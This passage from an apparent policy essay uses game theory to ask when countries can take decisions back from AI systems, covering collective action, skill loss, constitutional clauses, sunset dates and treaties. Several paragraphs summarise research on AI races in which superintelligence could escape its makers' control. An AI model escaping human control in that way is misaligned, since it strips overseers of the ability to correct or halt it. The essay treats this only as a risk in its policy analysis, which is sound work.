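All these comparisons depend on *h* − *d*, the value of withdrawal to a country with no rivals. A country is better off withdrawing while its neighbour keeps its system only if *h* − *d* is larger than the penalty, *p*, and better off withdrawing when its neighbour does only if *h* − *d* is larger than the rival's gain, *g*. The penalty therefore determines whether a country would benefit from going first, and the rival's gain determines whether it would benefit from going back to AI once its neighbour had also withdrawn.

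| Value of *h* − *d* | What each country does | Is joint withdrawal better than joint keeping? |
|---|---|---|
| Below −*e* | Keeps its system | No |
| Above −*e*, below both *g* and *p* | Keeps its system (prisoner's dilemma) | Yes |
| Above *g*, below *p* | Copies its neighbour (assurance game) | Yes |
| Above *p*, below *g* | Does the opposite of its neighbour | Yes |
| Above both *g* and *p* | Withdraws | Yes |

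The fourth row is a game of *chicken*, in which each country would rather withdraw than have both systems running, but would prefer that the other withdraw instead. This game arises only if the rival gains more than the withdrawing country loses, which is probably unusual in trade, where some of the lost business goes elsewhere.

The spillover *e* affects whether joint withdrawal is worthwhile but not what each country does alone, because a country cannot stop its neighbour's system by switching off its own. A collective-action problem can therefore arise without competition. For example, if *p* and *g* were zero, *d* were 2, *h* were 1.5 and *e* were 1, each country would keep its system and suffer 2.5, although each would lose only 2 if both withdrew. River pollution that crosses a border creates the same problem.

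Withdrawal can therefore be a collective-action problem for one decision and not for another in the same country. For bail hearings, *p* and *g* are close to zero, so a country can put judges back in charge as soon as the benefit at home exceeds the cost of the judges. For strikes on rocket launchers, *p* and *g* are both very large.

Two countries can also have different values of *h*. If *h* is 9 in one and 4 in the other, the badly harmed country withdraws and gets −9, while its neighbour keeps its system and gets +1. The first country withdraws even without an agreement, but it would still gain 7 from one. The neighbour would lose 3 by joining, so it has no reason to sign unless it gets something in return.

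### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose a minister in the assurance game thinks her neighbour will withdraw with probability *q*. With a rival's gain of 1, withdrawing is her better choice when *q* is above (*d* + *p* − *h*)/(*p* − *g*), which is 4/5. If the penalty for withdrawing alone were 3 instead of 6, the threshold would be 1/2. With a smaller penalty, she therefore doesn't need to be as confident that her neighbour will withdraw.

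Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They discuss developing AI but not taking authority back from systems already in use. They accept the assumption that motivates the race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that a technology that powerful could provoke a rival into attacking before it was finished, escape its makers' control, or give the few people who ran it enough power to end democracy at home. Because racing could harm even the country that wins, each country should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

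In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. The other payoffs are 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for the one left behind, if they are read in the order that fits the argument. On this reading, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The threshold is low because a race is so much worse than mutual restraint.

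Their other example shows how far the choice depends on beliefs. Suppose American leaders think that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will develop it, which they regard as equally bad. They will go ahead, even though they know they are risking human survival. They would hold back if they thought China's chance was 5 per cent.

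Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are much less hopeful about a voluntary halt to AI development. They point out that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that thinks defeat is worse than a shared catastrophe may race where Katzke and Futerman expect it to hold back. The two papers disagree mainly about how governments rank these outcomes, which can't be settled mathematically.

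Less is at stake in withdrawal than in the development of superintelligence. A neighbour that keeps its customs software will not conquer anyone with it, but it has less to fear from being the only one to carry on, because the software will not destroy it. Katzke and Futerman also think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and AI will be spread throughout society. They are optimistic only about arms control for superintelligence, which is not yet part of any economy, whereas withdrawal concerns systems that already are. An inspector can tell whether a customs office has any staff, but it is harder to tell whether the staff make the decisions or just approve what the software proposes.

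Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also easier to sustain if the countries face it every year. Suppose the scores in the first example are yearly, and both countries withdraw on the understanding that if one brings its system back, the other will too. A country that cheats gets +1 instead of −2 in the first year, then −5 instead of −2 in every later year. It gains 3 once and loses 3 every year after that, so a government that gives next year at least half as much weight as this one has no reason to cheat. But if the neighbour takes five years to notice, each year has to count for at least 87 per cent as much as the year before. Many ministers with an election coming would give later years less weight than that. The threat is also weaker if shipping lines that have moved don't come back.

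### More than two countries

Most countries have many competitors. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to obtain things that would benefit every member, because each member bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small part of the benefit, and those who contribute nothing still share in the result. Small groups do better, since each member's share is larger, and sometimes one member gains enough to provide the benefit alone. Large groups usually need compulsion, or a reward that goes only to contributors.

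Olson's argument applies directly to harm that crosses borders. If a country with ten neighbours switches off a dangerous system, all ten are safer, but that country alone bears the loss. By the same argument, an agreement should be easier to reach when only two or three countries have to join. If the United States and China were the only serious competitors in some field, having just two parties would make agreement easier, though their mutual suspicion might cancel that advantage.

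Thomas Schelling, another economist, asked how each person's best choice depends on how many others choose each option. "Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving" (1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because their opponents did. Some thought a helmet slowed them down a little or made them look timid. No player could make all the others wear helmets, but one said that if the league did, they would all wear them and nobody would mind.

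Schelling's method shows how many countries a withdrawal needs. Suppose eleven countries face the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty, gain and spillover vary in proportion to how many of the other ten have kept their systems or withdrawn.

| Countries that withdraw | Result for each that withdraws | Result for each that keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −5 |
| 6 | −5.5 | −1.4 |
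| 7 | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| 11 | −2 | – |

Six countries that withdraw together do worse than if none had withdrawn, but seven do slightly better. So an agreement can benefit its members without including every country. But when seven withdraw, the other four do even better, and any member would gain by leaving the agreement.

If the rival's gain is 1 instead of 5, a large enough group becomes stable. Once more than eight of the other ten countries have withdrawn, each country does better by joining them than by staying out. Below that number, members leave. Two sets of countries with identical interests could therefore end up with AI in charge almost everywhere in one and people in charge in the other, depending on how many countries withdrew at the start.

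### Does pressing ahead always pay?

The best-known models of AI competition are about the pace of development, but they still help show which assumptions lead to a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can take more precautions, which make its AI more likely to be safe but slow it down. Suppose full precautions set a team back one unit of progress and guarantee a safe AI, while half precautions set it back half a unit and give a 50 per cent chance of a safe AI. Two teams know each other's progress, and each cares only about winning. A team that leads by 0.2 units can give up only 0.2 units for precautions, because if it gave up more, the other team could overtake it by taking none. The leader's AI then has a 20 per cent chance of being safe.

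Hostility matters as well as the size of the lead. If each team thinks a safe victory for the other is half as good as its own, the leader can take precautions of 0.4. The follower could then win only by cutting its own precautions to 0.2, and it would do just as well by letting the more careful leader finish.

In this model, more teams, more hostility and better information about rivals' capabilities can all increase the danger. Teams that know they are nearly level also know they must cut corners. In the assurance game, information reduces the danger, because a minister can safely withdraw authority from AI only after seeing that her neighbour has done so. The two kinds of information are different, so countries could in principle let each other check who runs their customs offices without revealing how good their newest software is.

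*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause work on superintelligence or race to build it. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and leaves the severity of the disaster open.

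Their formulas give two thresholds for the harm from the disaster when two states are evenly matched, there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the loser gets nothing. If the harm is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. The lower threshold applies when the rival has paused and the upper one when it is still racing, so they correspond to *g* and *p* in the customs example.

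The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning by sprinting. They also fall if the loser shares some of the benefits. When one state is well ahead, another outcome is possible, in which the leader thinks it safe to pause and the laggard races to catch up.

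Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. They think it is becoming more likely, because polls, open letters and government declarations since 2023 show growing concern about losing control. The mathematical point is sound, but the evidence that governments have changed their minds is weak. A government can sign a declaration without giving up much, and the model depends on how bad the people in charge think a disaster would be.

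*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with the help of AI, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy. There must be several independent parties, and their choices must harm one another. Each must do better by pressing ahead than by holding back, whatever the others do (*dominance*). All must prefer universal restraint to a universal race, and there must be no practical way to enforce restraint. Dasdan thinks AI development meets all five.

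Dasdan's proof allows restraint to last without dominance, so dominance is the condition to examine. The argument for it is that a company that accelerates while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while they accelerate may be ruined. This shows that *g* and *p* are large, but not that they are larger than the benefit of restraint, which dominance also requires. Elsewhere Dasdan argues that the winner of a race would probably release an unsafe system before learning to control it, so winning would have negative value. If that is right, racing alone is worse than holding back together, dominance fails, and the companies are in an assurance game.

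It matters whether withdrawal is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because the two need different remedies. Dasdan counts bank runs as a case of dominance, in which withdrawing is the best choice whatever others do, but a depositor wants to withdraw only if she thinks others will. Governments largely ended runs by ordinary depositors by insuring their savings, without forbidding anyone to withdraw. In a true prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a country that is certain its neighbour will withdraw authority from AI still does better by keeping its own system.

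Dasdan's strongest example of dominance is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Neither could have held back without losing soldiers and territory. But the penalty for restraint is highest in open war, so the example is a poor guide to the choices facing customs offices or insurers.

Working hours are a closer comparison. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that technology would shorten the working week to 15 hours. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people work roughly twice as long as he expected. Dasdan blames competition between firms, since a firm that cut its hours alone would lose customers to firms that didn't. Yet Western European countries have kept shorter hours than the United States for decades, largely through labour laws and unions, and have remained rich. Dasdan regards this as a costly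 exception that competition gradually weakens, but Europe's example also shows that a country can give up some output for a long time even if others don't.

### Withdrawing without proof of harm

The amount *h* − *d* is also the largest penalty that a country can accept when it withdraws alone. With a direct cost of 2, a country can accept a penalty of up to 7 if it suffers harm of 9, up to 2 if the harm is 4, and up to 0.5 if the harm is 2.5.

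This matters most for people who want decisions back only because they would rather make them. In Locke's account, the people can weigh an abuse of power against the cost of withdrawal, whereas Utah needs no reason to end its prescription programme. If a whole country used a right like Utah's to withdraw authority from a system that worked well, *h* would be small, and even a modest loss of trade could outweigh it. A right to withdraw at will covers more cases than one that requires proof of harm, but competition is most likely to block withdrawal in those additional cases.

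Self-government can be counted as a benefit in its own right, which makes rule by software a harm even when the software decides well. People who feel strongly enough about this would withdraw authority from AI. But ministers would have difficulty defending any figure they put on this benefit, because trade statistics include lost orders but not the value of self-government.

### How reliance raises the direct cost

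So far the direct cost has been a constant 2, but it probably rises the longer a country relies on AI. One part of it is the benefit the country loses while it goes without the system, such as faster clearance. The other is the cost of rebuilding *fallback capacity*, the trained people, procedures and equipment needed to do the work without AI. That cost is small while the clerks who used to do the work are still employed, and grows after they leave.

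David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, observed that a new technology is easy to control at first, when people don't yet know what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to control by the time they know. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies this to AI and notes Collingridge's advice to keep decisions about technology flexible or reversible, so that people can correct unforeseen mistakes. In the customs example, a country learns the true size of *h* only after *d* has risen.

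Hendrycks and colleagues describe how reliance on AI could grow. A company first lets AI write emails, then supervise departments, and then run supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each step makes business faster and more complicated, so people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, removing the systems would risk economic collapse, and nobody remembers how to do the work. They compare this to the power grid, which a country could not switch off without enormous harm.

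Their account is a prediction and includes no measurements. They call the entanglement "irreversible", which may be too strong, because a country can train new clerks if it has several years and can afford to pay them.

Some early evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a difference between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop. These doctors still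 made the decisions themselves, and people who had handed a task over completely would get even less practice.

A country can begin to lose skilled workers before it hands over any authority, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people stop training for work they expect machines to take over. For example, it may be short of customs officers even if it drops its plan to automate customs.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent backup systems and human expertise, and testing the changeover in advance, so that withdrawal remains possible in practice. The backup has to be independent of whatever might go wrong. A second copy of the same customs software would keep goods moving if a computer failed, but it would not help if the software were the reason for withdrawing.

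### Why competition makes it worse

Spare staff cost money, and competitors without them can charge less. Suppose keeping enough trained managers to run the factory by hand raises the pump maker's cost per pump from 80 to 82. At a price of 90 it still earns 8 on each pump, so it may think the managers are worth the extra cost. If rivals then push the price down to 82, it earns nothing and its owners will dismiss the spare managers. The company had little reason to keep them anyway, because the main benefit goes to the public, which might one day want to take the decisions back from AI.

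Military rivalry sometimes has the opposite effect. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. An army that expects attacks on its AI systems has a similar reason to keep officers who can work without them. Commercial rivals rarely sabotage each other's software, so they have less need for this precaution.

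Rules that bind every competitor can also preserve skills. Airlines must regularly test their pilots, including on emergencies that most pilots will never face. No airline can save money by skipping the tests, so running them doesn't put any airline at a price disadvantage.

### When an agreement comes too late

In the first example, each country got −2 if both withdrew authority from AI and −5 if neither did. If the direct loss from withdrawing rises above 5, withdrawing together becomes worse than keeping AI in authority. An agreement can remove the penalty and the rival's gain, but it can't remove a direct loss that arises because the clerks who did the work retired ten years ago.

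A country can pass through several of the earlier cases before reaching this point. Suppose that, for the pair of countries whose systems do serious harm (*h* = 9), *d* starts at 2 and rises by half a point a year while the other quantities stay the same.

| Years since the handover | Direct cost | What each country needs before it will withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Nothing from its neighbour |
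| 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 | Confidence that its neighbour will withdraw too |
| 4 to 16 | 4 to 10 | An agreement that someone can enforce |
| After 16 | Above 10 | Joint withdrawal no longer pays |

For the first two years, either country could withdraw alone. Two years later, even full trust between them is not enough to make withdrawal worthwhile, although the system does no less harm and the neighbour is no more hostile. If the penalty for withdrawing alone also grew as rivals learned to use AI better, countries would have even less time to act alone. The direct loss from withdrawing is only assumed to rise by half a point a year, and it might level off once the staff who knew the old methods had gone.

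A country that has reached the last row could still hire and train people before withdrawing. That would lower the direct cost again, but the country would have to pay for the new staff while the AI system was still doing their work, which would put it at a disadvantage against neighbours without that expense.

Keeping the staff from the beginning would be cheaper. Suppose keeping enough customs officers in practice costs each country 0.3 a year and prevents the direct cost from rising. If both countries do it, each raises its port charges slightly and neither loses ships, but if only one does, some ships will move to the cheaper port. Keeping fallback capacity can therefore be a collective-action problem too, but a country that does it alone risks losing a few ships rather than most of its trade.

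## What a national constitutional clause can and cannot secure

A constitution could require a government to maintain its customs officers' skills even when ministers would rather save the money. It could also reserve certain functions for people, give anyone affected by an important decision the right to have a person make it, or set a *sunset date*, on which an AI system's authority ends unless the legislature renews it. An ordinary law could do the same, but a constitutional clause is harder to change because an amendment usually needs a larger majority, a second vote or a referendum.

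### Clauses in force and clauses proposed

The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018 it has let people refuse a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A member state that wants software to decide benefit claims can therefore pass a law allowing it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed one gap by holding that producing a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

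Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess asylum claims, so that a person can understand and override their output and stop them. The article doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work after a system stops. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had argued that technical standards weren't ready and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive.

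Both articles are ordinary EU legislation, not constitutional law, but they override national law, so no single member state can repeal them. Britain could once it left the EU, and a 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with looser rules that allow most automated decisions as long as people can contest them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee wants stronger safeguards because a "human in the loop" who lacks information or independence cannot properly check a machine's decision. Even if Parliament passed such a law, a later Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority, as it can any British law.

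The Swiss canton of Zurich considered putting such a right into its constitution. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* contains the text of a popular initiative for a right not to be judged by a machine and a right to an offline life. The right to an offline life would help keep withdrawal possible, because if residents can insist on dealing with the canton in person, it has to employ people who can serve them.

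Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose stricter limits in *The Digital Gorilla*, an academic proposal rather than a draft law. They would bar AI from decisions that need human judgement, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, just as a bill of rights bars a state from certain acts. They would also put sunset clauses on AI systems' decision-making authority, modelled on emergency powers that expire unless a legislature renews them.

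The US Congress is considering narrower rules, all as ordinary law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which covers human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar requirement into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also effectively ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

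Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require human oversight whenever the military intentionally used an AI weapon to kill. The bill exempts missile defence, presumably because a human check would take too long. Commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. That requirement would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, while use of the AI system would continue.

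Greece comes closest to a national constitutional clause on AI. The proposed text begins "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", then requires that risks be reduced and the advantages fully realised (Associated Press, *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, 2026). In the September 2026 vote, 161 members were in favour and 95 against, with 37 voting present (Proto Thema, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*). Because the proposal fell short of 180 votes, it will need 180 of the 300 members in the next parliament (Mareta, *Greece is revising its constitution*, 2026). Mareta argues that the whole revision serves the governing party's programme, and that only that party and some independents supported it.

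The Greek clause does not reserve any function for people or end any delegation of authority to AI. A citizen could cite it to demand that the government switch off a harmful customs system, but the government could cite the same sentence to keep the system, because the clause also requires it to make full use of AI's advantages. A court would have to decide how to interpret the clause.

### What a clause changes in the game

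In the customs example from the discussion of collective action, a country ended up at −9 if it withdrew alone and at −5 if both it and its neighbour kept their systems. A clause ordering withdrawal can't reduce the competitive penalty or the rival's gain, because it binds only the country's own officials, and shipping lines decide where ships go. But the clause does make it unconstitutional for a minister to keep the system. If she withdraws for that reason while the neighbour keeps its system, her country falls from −5 to −9, and the people who bear the loss have a reason to demand an amendment.

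A country can most easily keep functions reserved to people where doing so carries little competitive penalty, as in the courts. A constitutional clause is still useful there, because a future government might hand sentencing to software to save money and find a few years later that it had too few trained judges to take the work back.

Some laws reach beyond a country's own officials. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so a foreign lender can't avoid Article 22 by staying abroad. As in the insurance example, such a rule protects domestic companies only in their home market, and putting it in a constitution would not make it apply more widely.

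A right to a human decision can reduce harm at home, because reviewers catch some of the system's mistakes. It also preserves a little of the capacity to return to human decisions, but probably not enough. Suppose a tax office makes a million decisions a year, people contest 2 per cent of them, and one officer can review 2,000. Ten officers can handle the appeals, but the office would need 500 to make every decision by hand.

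A duty to maintain fallback capacity has the clearest effect on the numbers. Under the earlier assumptions, ten years of reliance raise the direct cost from 2 to 7, but a duty costing 0.3 a year keeps it at 2. The table shows the results for countries with serious (9) and moderate (4) harm at home.

| After ten years | Both keep their systems | It withdraws alone | Both withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
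| Serious harm, no fallback duty | −10 | −14 | −7 |
| Serious harm, fallback duty | −10.3 | −9 | −2 |
| Moderate harm, no fallback duty | −5 | −14 | −7 |
| Moderate harm, fallback duty | −5.3 | −9 | −2 |

The duty lets the badly harmed country withdraw without waiting for anyone. The moderately harmed country would still lose too much by acting alone, but an agreement with its neighbour remains worth having. Without the duty, the moderately harmed country would be better off leaving both systems running. The example ignores the few ships a country would lose if it paid for spare officers and its neighbour didn't.

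Existing laws require much less than this. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 2025, banks must have tested plans for leaving a technology supplier that an important function depends on. A bank can comply with a plan to switch to another supplier's AI system. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* describes a companion bill, the WARP Act, under which the Pentagon would assess how AI affects soldiers' skills. An assessment could show that the skills were fading, but someone would still have to pay for training. A constitutional duty might have the same problem, since a court can more easily stop a government from doing something than make it spend money well. Regular drills would help, because an auditor can check whether an office ran without its AI system for a day.

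### What a sunset date does

A sunset date changes what happens when a legislature can't agree. Suppose 45 of 100 members want to keep an AI system in charge, 35 want to end its authority, and 20 won't vote for either. If ending its authority takes 51 votes, the system stays in charge, but if a sunset date means that renewal takes 51 votes, its authority ends. In 2020 an American surveillance power lapsed because the House and the Senate couldn't agree on the terms of renewal, even though each had voted to renew it in some form.

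But legislators who face a heavy penalty for withdrawing will usually vote to renew. German troops can take part in armed operations abroad only with the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, which usually grants it for a year at a time. The Bundestag repeatedly extended the Afghan mission for almost twenty years, and the troops left in 2021 only after the United States had decided to leave. The Americans were allies, not rivals, but the regular votes did not make it easier for Germany to leave without them.

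The date also has to come early enough. In the example with serious harm, a country could withdraw alone only during the first two years, so a review after five years would come too late unless the country had kept its officers in practice. More frequent reviews also have a drawback, because each vote would give investors a new reason to hold back.

### Germany's limit on borrowing

Germany has tested how long a constitutional clause can withstand outside pressure, though its clause concerned public debt. Since 2009 the Basic Law, the German constitution, has limited the federal government's structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, to 0.35 per cent of national output. The Constitutional Court enforced the limit in November 2023, when it struck down the transfer of €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund. The dispute over how to fill the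 gap helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after promising to keep the constitutional limit on government borrowing. Within days President Trump quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president and suspended military aid to the country, which made Germans doubt that the United States would defend Europe. On 4 March Merz proposed exempting defence spending above 1 per cent of output. If Germany spends 3.5 per cent of its output on defence, the government can now borrow the 2.5 per cent above that threshold without breaching the limit.

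The clause had constrained governments for over a decade, and loosening it took 17 days. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses of parliament, and this one had them by 21 March. The outgoing Bundestag voted on it in its last days because parties that might have blocked it were about to hold more than a third of the seats.

Outside pressure explains only part of this. The same package allowed €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure and climate projects, which the parties whose votes Merz needed had demanded, and many economists had long thought the limit too strict. Fear of war is also the hardest kind of pressure to resist, and Germany would probably not have given up a clause so quickly if keeping it had only meant losing some exports. But the limit still covers most other federal spending. By analogy, a clause that kept people in charge of both courts and weapons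 might lose its military part in a crisis and keep the rest.

A stricter amendment procedure may not prevent this. In Greece, parliament can't begin another revision until five years after the last, and each revision involves two successive parliaments. A government in a hurry might reinterpret the clause instead of amending it. Japan has never amended Article 9 of its constitution, which renounces war, but in 2014 its cabinet reinterpreted the article to allow Japan to help defend an ally under attack. An AI clause that required "human control" would be easy to reinterpret, since an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike is in some sense in control.

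### Austria's ban on nuclear power

Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted much longer. In a 1978 referendum, 50.5 per cent of voters opposed starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary law that year and made the ban constitutional in 1999.

Austria's ban on nuclear plants might have lasted because Austrians could still import electricity, including nuclear electricity. Austria has bought more electricity than it sold in most years since 2001, some of it from the Czech Republic, which relies heavily on nuclear power. Until 2018 Austria also shared a single wholesale electricity price with Germany, so a factory in Linz paid about the same for power as one in Bavaria.

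But until about 2000, Austria usually sold more electricity than it bought, so net imports can't explain how its ban on nuclear power lasted through the first two decades. Rivers provided most of the country's power, and utilities built a coal plant near Zwentendorf to replace some of what the nuclear plant there would have produced. The nuclear plant's output would probably have been about 5 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 7 per cent of what Austria uses today. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 turned many more Austrians against nuclear power. Trade helped, especially in winter when the rivers run low, but the ban would probably have survived with fewer imports and more coal.

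The ban was also easy to keep because Austria gave up a plant that had never operated, so nobody depended on it. Its neighbours gained little at its expense, since new nuclear plants have been slow and expensive to build. In the game's terms, the direct cost and the competitive penalty were both small. A country that withdrew AI from its factories after ten years of use could not expect either to be small. Imports could still help its buyers, as they helped Austria's, but would not help the domestic pump maker.

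The ban can't protect Austrians from an accident at a foreign reactor either. The Czech plant at Temelín is about 60 kilometres from the border. Austria also went to court to stop Britain from subsidising a new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point, and lost in 2020. In the game, the risk from foreign reactors is harm that spills over from abroad, which no country can end by changing its own constitution.

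### Who may order a withdrawal

Constitutional clauses are still useful, because a country also needs to know who has the right to act. In Utah, members of the medical licensing board wanted to halt the prescription programme and state officials refused. A constitution can settle such disputes in advance, and it can give the power to halt a system to people who do not benefit from it.

A constitutional clause could also make withdrawal harder to ignore. Lindblom argued that governments often keep a measure off the agenda when they expect markets to punish it. If a quarter of a parliament's members could force a public vote on whether an AI system should keep its authority, ministers would have to defend their choice. Germany's Basic Law already gives a quarter of the Bundestag a similar power, to demand a committee of inquiry.

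In the armed forces, the question of who may give the order also arises after a strike. The *HALO Act* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, would give the Pentagon 90 days from the date it becomes law to write rules for a clear chain of command over each AI system used in decisions on force. That would identify the officers who answer for a system, but it wouldn't give them enough time or information to question its recommendations. The British committee warned that a person without either provides little oversight.

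### Bargaining with tied hands

A clause that doesn't change the penalty might still help a country negotiate it away. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who plainly can't make a concession leaves the other side to concede. Robert Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988) developed the idea by describing diplomacy as a *two-level game*, in which leaders bargain with each other abroad and must also win approval at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval at home a country's *win-set*. A smaller win-set can get a country better terms but makes a deal less likely.

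Suppose the two ports negotiate over the share of cargo that officers, rather than AI, must clear. The neighbour would accept any share up to 60 per cent, and the home country's minister would settle for 20. They might agree on 40. If the home constitution requires at least 50 per cent, only deals between 50 and 60 remain, so the home country secures a higher share than it otherwise would. But if the neighbour won't go above 40, there is no deal, and the home country must have officers clear half its cargo while its neighbour can choose any share.

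Denmark gained from a constraint of this kind. Its constitution requires either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum to transfer sovereign powers, and in 1992 voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. The treaty needed every member's approval, and the other members wanted it enough to let Denmark opt out of the single currency and several other parts. Danes approved it the next year. Austria's constitution gave Austria no comparable power over the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín. Austria did get safety commitments from the Czech government, but mainly because the Czechs needed its consent to join the EU, and they still opened the plant.

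Leaders seem to gain from tied hands less often than the theory suggests. Peter Evans concluded from the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which he edited with Harold Jacobson and Putnam, that leaders rarely tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic seldom worked when they did. Most preferred to stay free to compromise.

A clause that orders withdrawal by a fixed date, regardless of what other countries do, gives up the country's bargaining power. The neighbour knows it can get +1 by keeping its own system running after the other is switched off, so it has no reason to accept the −2 from joint withdrawal.

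A conditional clause would work better. Suppose the constitution required the country to withdraw if its neighbour did, and to stay out for as long as its neighbour stayed out. The neighbour could then no longer get +1. It would get −5 if it kept its system, because both countries would keep theirs, and −2 if it withdrew, because both would withdraw. In principle, one country's clause could solve the two-country dilemma. But the neighbour would have to withdraw first, and would get −9 if the other country broke its promise. It would want to know how a court would verify that the other country's officers were really making the decisions, and how quickly that country's parliament could amend the clause, given that Germany amended its constitution in 17 days.

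Even a perfectly reliable clause can't secure joint withdrawal if the neighbour doesn't want it. Suppose the neighbour's AI system does harm of only 0.5 at home. The neighbour gets −1.5 when both systems run and −2 when both stop, so it prefers to keep both running, and tightening the other country's clause won't change that. The country with the clause would need to offer the neighbour something or accept the penalty.

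Rivals may want an agreement on some functions of AI but not on others. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Frudd 2026, in the Epoch Times). Bessent said in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race. If his account is right, an American law that kept people in charge of major strikes could help Washington negotiate the details with Beijing, while a law that slowed American AI companies would probably just be a concession.

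## International arrangements that would make withdrawal affordable

A conditional clause in one country's constitution helps only if the neighbour trusts that country's courts to enforce it. Governments can avoid part of that problem by putting the condition in a treaty, which can also change what each country gains or loses by taking decisions back from AI. The treaty could be a *joint pact*, in which rivals withdraw together and penalise any country that keeps its system, or a *protection scheme*, in which each country decides for itself whether to withdraw and others cover some of its loss if it withdraws alone.

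### What a charge or a payment would do

In the customs example, each country got −5 if both kept their systems and −2 if both withdrew. A country that withdrew alone got −9, and its neighbour got +1.

Suppose the two countries sign a pact that lets a country that has withdrawn charge its neighbour's ships for as long as the neighbour keeps its system. If the charge costs the neighbour 4, being the only one to keep its system brings it −3 instead of +1, and it does better to withdraw as well. Any charge above 3 has this effect. But a country that withdraws while its neighbour doesn't still gets −9, so a minister who expects the neighbour to keep its system will keep hers. The charge turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The ministers still need some reason to be confident that the other country will withdraw, such as a fixed date on which both switch over.

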